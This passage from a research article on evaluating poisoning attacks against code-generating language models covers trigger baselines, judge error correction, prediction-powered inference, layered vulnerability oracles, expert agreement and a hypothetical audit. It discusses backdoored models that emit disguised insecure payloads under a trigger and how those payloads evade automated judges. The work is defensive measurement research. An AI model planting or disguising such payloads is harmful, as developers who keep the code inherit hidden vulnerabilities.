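| ECB mode, 6 billion | 45%, then 41% | Not reported | 12%, then 13% | Not reported |

The model suggested ECB for slightly more prompts without the trigger than with it, so there is no sign that the trigger worked. If the study had reported only the 41%, the ECB result would have looked like a partial success. Rubel and colleagues give no p-value when the change does not favor the attack. For unsafe deserialization, the trigger clearly had some effect, but it rarely made most of a prompt's completions insecure.

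Comparing results with and without the trigger is also useful after a defense. After fine-pruning, the model with the path traversal attack still produced at least one insecure completion for 22% of the prompts with the trigger and 25% of those without it, so the remaining flaws were probably ones that the model writes anyway.

A baseline without the trigger removes some of the judge's errors. If $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same for both versions of the prompts, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

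$$q_{\text{trigger}} - q_{\text{clean}} = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_{\text{trigger}} - p_{\text{clean}}).$$

Subtracting the measured rate of vulnerable completions without the trigger from the rate with it removes the constant share of false alarms, along with real flaws that the model writes equally often in both cases. Missed flaws still make the difference too small. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the true rates are 40% with the trigger and 5% without it, the observed difference is about 30 points instead of 35.

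If the trigger brings out a disguised payload, the judge's sensitivity differs with and without the trigger, and subtracting the observed rates no longer gives a reliable estimate of the trigger's effect. At a sensitivity of 20% with the trigger and 90% without it, the observed rates are 11% and 9.25%, respectively. The trigger's real effect is 35 points, but the observed difference is less than 2. If the true rate without the trigger were 10% instead of 5%, the trigger would appear to make the code safer.

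False alarms also cancel less completely when we compare attack@k with and without the trigger. Suppose the trigger makes the model write the payload for 40% of prompts, the judge flags at least one completion for each of those prompts, and the model otherwise writes only safe code. If the judge also wrongly flags each safe completion with an independent probability of 2%, attack@50 is 78% with the trigger and 64% without it. The difference is about 15 points instead of 40, because many of the affected prompts would have counted as insecure anyway through false alarms.

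If poisoning makes the model write the payload even without the trigger, subtracting the clean rate as a baseline also hides that part of the harm, however accurate the judge is. A second comparison, with an unpoisoned model, would reveal it.

### Combining many machine labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, corrects a judge's total without first estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels all the completions, and people label a small random sample of them. The method then uses the difference between the two sets of labels on the sample to correct the total.

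Suppose a study has 10,000 completions from the disguised attack, and the judge flags 11% of them as vulnerable. People check a random 200 and find that 41% are vulnerable, but the judge flagged only 12% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 29 points too low on the sample, and adding 29 points to the overall 11% gives an estimate of 40%.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the machine labels get:

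$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that people found vulnerable, and $q_{\text{all}}$ and $q_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares the judge flagged overall and in the sample. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives the simple method above, and with $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the judge. The method uses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise.

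How much the machine labels help depends on the judge. For the plain attack, where the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.86. Combined with a very large number of machine labels, the 200 human labels are as informative as about 740 human labels alone. For the disguised attack, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.37, and the same combination is only as informative as about 210 human labels. The estimate is still usable, with a 95% confidence interval that extends about 7 points on either side, because the method relies mainly on the human labels instead of dividing by a number close to zero.

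The human labels have to come from the same condition as the completions being scored. On the plain attack, the judge's rate is 39% and the true rate is 40%, so the correction is 1 point. The same correction would change the disguised attack's rate from 11% to 12%. Lee and colleagues show that the simple method can also give the wrong rate when the judge's error rates stay the same but the share of vulnerable code changes. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is correct in that case, so it is the better choice if there is good evidence that the error rates have not changed.

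PPI++ did not fully solve the problem in Fiedler's biology test either. With human labels for both models, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. The 95% interval, 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true lead.

Labeling each condition separately also takes a lot of work. A study that tests three attacks, each with and without the trigger and before and after one defense, has 12 conditions. At 200 labels per condition, people would have to judge 2,400 completions.

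## What would a sound vulnerability oracle require?

An automatic judge that needed no correction would save the work of human labeling, but no such judge can exist for programs in general. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. Rice's theorem covers what a program does when it runs, such as whether a visitor can inject a script into a page, but not how its code is written, such as whether a file contains `jinja2.Template(`.

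A small change to the greeting function shows why:

```python
    name = request.args.get("name")
    mystery()
    return "<p>Hello " + name + "</p>"
```

Suppose a function calls `mystery()`, which stands for any calculation that has no effect on the page, before returning a page with a cross-site scripting flaw. The function is vulnerable only if `mystery()` finishes, because otherwise the visitor never gets the page. A perfect oracle would therefore have to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

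So every automatic judge must miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or leave some programs undecided. The theorem sets no minimum for how often this happens, and a poisoning study is an easy case because the researchers have a finite set of short completions, know the payload, and choose the prompts and the template. They can also set a time limit. If `mystery()` takes more than ten seconds, the completion fails its functional test, whether or not it would ever have finished. They can find out whether a particular hostile input gets through within ten seconds by trying it. Untried inputs remain a source of error, but researchers can measure that error by checking a sample.

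### A stated definition and a stated setting

The definition must specify whether "vulnerable" means the attacker's payload, the weakness in any form, or a working exploit, and whether it covers one named weakness or all of them. Otherwise two judges may disagree only because they are answering different questions. To test a definition, two people can use it to label a few awkward completions separately, such as a direct Jinja call whose template escapes the name by hand. If their labels differ, the definition is incomplete.

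The setting specifies who controls the input and where the code runs. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined functions from the most widely used vulnerability datasets and found that more than 90% of them could not be classified as vulnerable or safe from the function alone. One example, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by a number passed in from elsewhere in the program. It crashes if that number is zero, but it is harmless if every caller rules out zero first.

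A completed Flask function is easier to judge, because the prompt usually contains the line that reads the visitor's input. But some flaws depend on rules that are not in the file. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite a page of OpenEMR, a medical records system, that had let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The correct permission check appeared only in another file. Some of the rewritten pages required administrator rights, which blocked unauthorized users but also the clinicians who were supposed to use the page.

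Researchers can test whether a judge takes the setting into account by giving it the direct Jinja call with two versions of `hello.html`, only one of which escapes the name. If both get the same label, the judge's decision does not depend on the template's escaping.

### Independence and measured errors

A tool that helped build an attack or a defense can't also score it, because the tool's mistakes may already have shaped the code. Lunghi and colleagues measured how much this matters for methods that feed an analyzer's warnings back to the model. On the RiskyPy benchmark, the share of programs that worked and set off no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The share that worked and were secure according to the benchmark's separate judge, a language model, rose significantly in only two.

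With Qwen2.5-72B, a method guided by Bandit raised the share of working programs without warnings from 19.2% to 47.0%, but the share of working, secure programs fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. Broken code can't explain these opposite changes, because both measures count only working programs.

Researchers can test the judge's independence by listing every tool they used to select training data, disguise payloads or tune a defense, and checking that the judge is not on the list. Choosing a different tool is not enough, because different tools can share rules. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the patterns that dominated Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, such as `eval()` and unsafe XML parsing, and their warnings rose and fell together on RiskyPy.

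Even an independent judge makes errors, so a study has to measure them on the outputs of the attack it is scoring, by comparing the judge's results with trusted labels for each program. Comparing only the totals can hide errors. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewers found 61% of 1,080 generated programs secure and Semgrep passed 60%, but Semgrep's precision and sensitivity imply that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 safe ones. The totals were close because these errors mostly cancelled out, which might not happen with a disguised payload.

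### Working code, a baseline and a record

A separate functional test keeps broken or useless code from counting as secure. The functional test itself needs checking too. Yu and colleagues ran several known solutions through the tests for each of their 145 tasks, which they built from real vulnerabilities. For the greeting function, the same checks would look like this:

| Known solution | Functional tests should | Exploit should |
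|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version: direct Jinja call | Pass | Succeed |
| Repaired version: `render_template()` | Pass | Fail |
| Another secure version, by someone who has not seen the repair | Pass | Fail |
| A version that refuses every visitor | Fail | Not matter |

The researchers ran the functional tests on the version that refuses everyone, and had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before all of them rejected it. They also ran everything repeatedly and found that three tasks needed more stable start-up scripts to give the same verdict each time. When people tried the exploits manually, they agreed with 95.7% of the automatic verdicts.

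The study also needs a baseline: an unpoisoned model, fine-tuned on the same clean files and sampled in the same way, to show which flaws the model would have written without the poisoning. Reviewing some of the baseline's flagged completions shows whether they contain real flaws or are false alarms.

Tool versions have to stay fixed because a rule update can change the score of an old attack. Lunghi and colleagues used a frozen copy of Semgrep's rules. When the judge is a language model accessed through a company's interface, the closest equivalent is a dated version, which the company may later withdraw. Scoring the same small set of completions at the start and end of a project would show whether the judge has changed.

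Finally, researchers should store every completion with its prompt, sampling settings and label, so that others can apply a better judge later. Others can test the archive by trying to reproduce the published rates from it alone. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested evidence for vulnerabilities in old C and C++ code this way. Where possible, it rebuilt and reran each experiment in a fresh container with no access to the original workspace.

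### A layered procedure

No single judge meets all these requirements, but several can divide the work:

1. Payload matching runs on every completion. It shows whether the model learned what the attacker planted, and has no say in whether the code is vulnerable.
2. Functional and exploit tests run on every completion that researchers can execute and whose flaw has a visible effect.
3. Held-out analyzers and language models judge every completion without a successful exploit, including those that could not run.
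4. Two experts review the disagreements and a random sample of everything else.

The results from the tests and the held-out judges determine what happens to each completion:

| Exploit test | Held-out judges | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not needed | Label vulnerable; review a random sample |
| Fails | All find nothing | Label safe for now; review a random sample |
| Fails | At least one reports the flaw | Expert review |
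| Cannot run | All agree | Accept their label for now; review a random sample |
| Cannot run | Disagree | Expert review |

The greeting function that deletes `<script>` from the name, for example, withstands the simple exploit but not one with an image tag. A flow query would probably report cross-site scripting, so the completion would go to the experts. Once they find the image tag exploit, the researchers can add it to the exploit test and rerun the test on all the stored completions. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, and the variants succeeded against 7.3% of the completions that had withstood the original.

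The judges should not see one another's results. In Liu and Gao's study, language models missed more real flaws after reading a tool's false report that the code was safe. A language model told that the exploit failed might also miss a real flaw.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler version of this division. Its benchmark uses exploit tests for flaws such as SQL injection, and a majority vote of language models for flaws such as weak cryptography or hard-coded passwords. A vote helps only if the models can distinguish safe code from vulnerable code. In the hand-checked sample by Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also 18 of the 21 safe ones, and Llama3.3-70B flagged all 42 programs. Requiring both models to flag a program would still have labeled 18 safe programs as vulnerable. Newer models may do much better, but researchers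 would have to check this on their own completions.

There could also be too many disagreements to review in full. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, static analysis and exploit tests disagreed on 36.8% of nearly 29,000 working completions. At that rate, the experts would have to review about 147 of every 400 working completions. A study of one well-known weakness would probably have fewer disagreements, and the experts could review a random sample of them and extrapolate to the rest.

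### How well do experts agree?

Expert labels serve as the standard for everything else, so it matters whether two experts would give the same ones. Studies usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept the same proportion of "secure" labels. Two experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study agreed on 33 of 50 programs, or 66%. One labeled 30 programs secure and the other 17, so they would have agreed on 46.8% by chance. Kappa is $(0.66-0.468)/(1-0.468)$, or 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

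Agreement is much higher when reviewers look for specific flaws. In *Persistent Human Feedback*, two reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted and reached a kappa of 0.94. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) reports 0.96 for two people who checked C programs against a fixed list of weaknesses. For *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of C and C++ functions written by language models, two raters saw only the function and the name of a weakness and reached 0.79.

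Lunghi and colleagues' experts judged a broader question, whether a program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. They had eight and seven years of experience, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their low agreement. They differed mainly in strictness. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the same expert called the program secure and the other did not. Zhang and Chen also compared two earlier sets of human labels for 70 functions and found a kappa of 0.55. One team had judged whether each function was vulnerable, and the other whether its existing label was accurate.

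These studies used different code, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference. Training raters also improves agreement. In *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management* (2022), a rater and one of the researchers used a guidebook of weaknesses to label files that configure servers, and their kappa rose from 0.47 to 1.0 by the end of training.

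For a poisoning study, the experts should therefore practice on completions outside the test set, then judge only whether each test completion contains the weakness that the attacker targeted. "Safe" then means only "free of this weakness". Asking the experts a broader question about a random sample can cover other flaws, but the labels are less reliable.

Reviewers should also work without knowing what the tools reported or which model wrote the code. Zhang and Chen withheld the automatic decisions from their two reviewers, even while the reviewers discussed their disagreements. Hiding the attack from reviewers is harder, because the trigger is part of the prompt and a disguised payload looks odd. If the trigger is a comment or a formatting style, researchers can remove it before the review without changing what the code does.

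It will remain unclear whether some completions are vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), three people labeled each function and the majority decided, but if any of them was unsure, a security expert led a discussion. Zhang and Chen let reviewers answer that the evidence was insufficient, and reviewers gave this answer in 24 of 581 decisions. Studies can report the number of vulnerable completions as a range, counting all unclear cases as safe for the lower end and as vulnerable for the upper end.

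### An audit of 400 completions

A small expert review can correct a large automatic count. In a hypothetical example, a poisoned model writes 400 completions and a static analyzer flags 60 of them, or 15%. Experts review all 60 and a random 85 of the other 340.

| | Completions | Reviewed | Found vulnerable | Estimated total vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 340 | 85 | 17 | 68 |
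| All | 400 | 145 | 71 | 122 |

In the unflagged sample, 17 of 85 completions (20%) are vulnerable. At that rate, an estimated 68 of all 340 unflagged completions are vulnerable. Adding the 54 vulnerable completions that the analyzer flagged gives 122 of 400, or 30.5%, about twice the analyzer's rate. If the experts had reviewed only the flagged completions, they would have removed six false alarms and lowered the rate to 13.5%, further from the estimate. The analyzer's precision is 90%, but its estimated sensitivity is only 44% (54 of 122).

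Gaps in real evaluations can be even larger. De Moura and colleagues cite an evaluation of GitHub Copilot code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

The uncertainty in the audit comes from the 255 completions that nobody read. With $N=340$ unflagged completions, $n=85$ reviewed and $p=0.2$ of those vulnerable, the standard error of the estimated total is

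$$N\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}} = 340\sqrt{0.75\times\frac{0.16}{84}} \approx 12.9.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 97 to 147 vulnerable completions out of 400, or about 24% to 37%. Even the low end is well above 15%. Reviewing 170 unflagged completions instead of 85 would narrow the interval from about ±6 percentage points to about ±4.

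This interval describes only these 400 completions. The model's underlying rate is less certain, because another 400 would give different results. If the completions were independent, the interval for the underlying rate would be about 23% to 38%, but completions for the same prompt resemble each other, which makes it wider. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) makes this point about its own 2,705 samples, which come from only 31 tasks. To account for this similarity, researchers can repeatedly draw whole prompts at random, with all their completions, and recalculate the rate each time. Yu and colleagues resampled whole software projects in the same way.

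An audit that finds no vulnerable completions still gives a rough upper limit on their share. If none of the 85 unflagged completions had been vulnerable, the true share among the 340 would probably be below about 3.5%, or 12 completions.

### Cost, safety and comparability

The most obvious objection to the audit is the time it would take. In *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022), two people needed 120 person-hours to check 317 functions, or about 23 person-minutes per function. At that rate, the 145 reviews in the audit would take 55 person-hours. In the Puppet study, one trained rater labeled 17,629 files in 745 hours, or about two and a half minutes each, which would put the audit at 12 person-hours for two reviewers. Checking completions for one known weakness would probably be closer to the faster rate. Still, auditing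 a study with 12 conditions would take about 150 to 660 person-hours.

Researchers can reduce the work of reviewing by labeling identical code once and applying the label to every copy, as long as the surrounding prompts don't differ in any way that affects the flaw. They should still count every copy. If this is still too much work, they can audit the study's most important comparison and describe the other results as unaudited.

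Experts also make mistakes, and each mistake in the unflagged sample has a large effect because every reviewed completion there represents four. If the reviewers wrongly called 5% of safe completions vulnerable, the true rate in the audit would be about 27% instead of 30.5%. If they instead missed 10% of vulnerable completions, it would be about 34%. Neither error would bring the rate near 15%. A mistake that both reviewers share would be more serious, because they would still agree with each other. Running an exploit against some of the completions they called safe would expose some of these shared mistakes.

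Publishing the stored completions could help attackers if the payloads are disguised, and people who collect public code could put the files into a new training set, which would spread the payload without further effort by an attacker. Publishing well-known flaws in plain form gives attackers little they could not already find. For disguised payloads, researchers could publish the labels and share the code on request, in an encrypted archive that automated collectors can't read. Anyone who runs the code should do so on an isolated machine, as *Security Tests as Executable Specifications* advises.

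A new oracle also makes results harder to compare with those of older papers. Yu and colleagues found that method rankings from static analysis and exploit tests agreed only moderately, so a fixed conversion between the two scores would be unreliable. Researchers can instead run the older oracle on the same completions and report both results. Payload matching is especially useful for this comparison because many earlier poisoning studies used some form of it.

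### Four numbers instead of one

A single attack success rate combines outcomes that can vary independently. In their study of poisoned repositories, Zhu and colleagues counted thefts and separately had a language model check whether the coding agent had warned the user. Running the tests led to the most thefts and to fewer warnings than installing the project, which a combined score would have hidden.

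Poisoning studies should report four rates:

- The payload rate is the share of all completions that contain the attacker's complete payload.
- The vulnerability rate is the share of all completions that are vulnerable under the stated definition.
- The detection rate is the share of vulnerable completions that a named detector flags.
- The functional rate is the share of all completions that pass the functional tests.

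Here is how the audited attack might look, again with invented numbers:

| | Poisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, without trigger | Unpoisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload rate | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| Vulnerability rate | 30.5% | 8% | 7% |
| Detection rate | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| Functional rate | 81% | 84% | 85% |

The payload appears almost only with the trigger, so the backdoor works. If every payload is vulnerable, another 6.5% of completions have the weakness in some other form, which is close to the unpoisoned model's rate. The detection rate is lower with the trigger, probably because the payload is harder to recognize than the model's ordinary mistakes. Poisoning has little effect on whether the code works.

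The table doesn't show how many completions are both vulnerable and functional, the ones a developer is most likely to keep. With the trigger, that share could be from 11.5% to 30.5%, so studies should also publish the labels for each completion.
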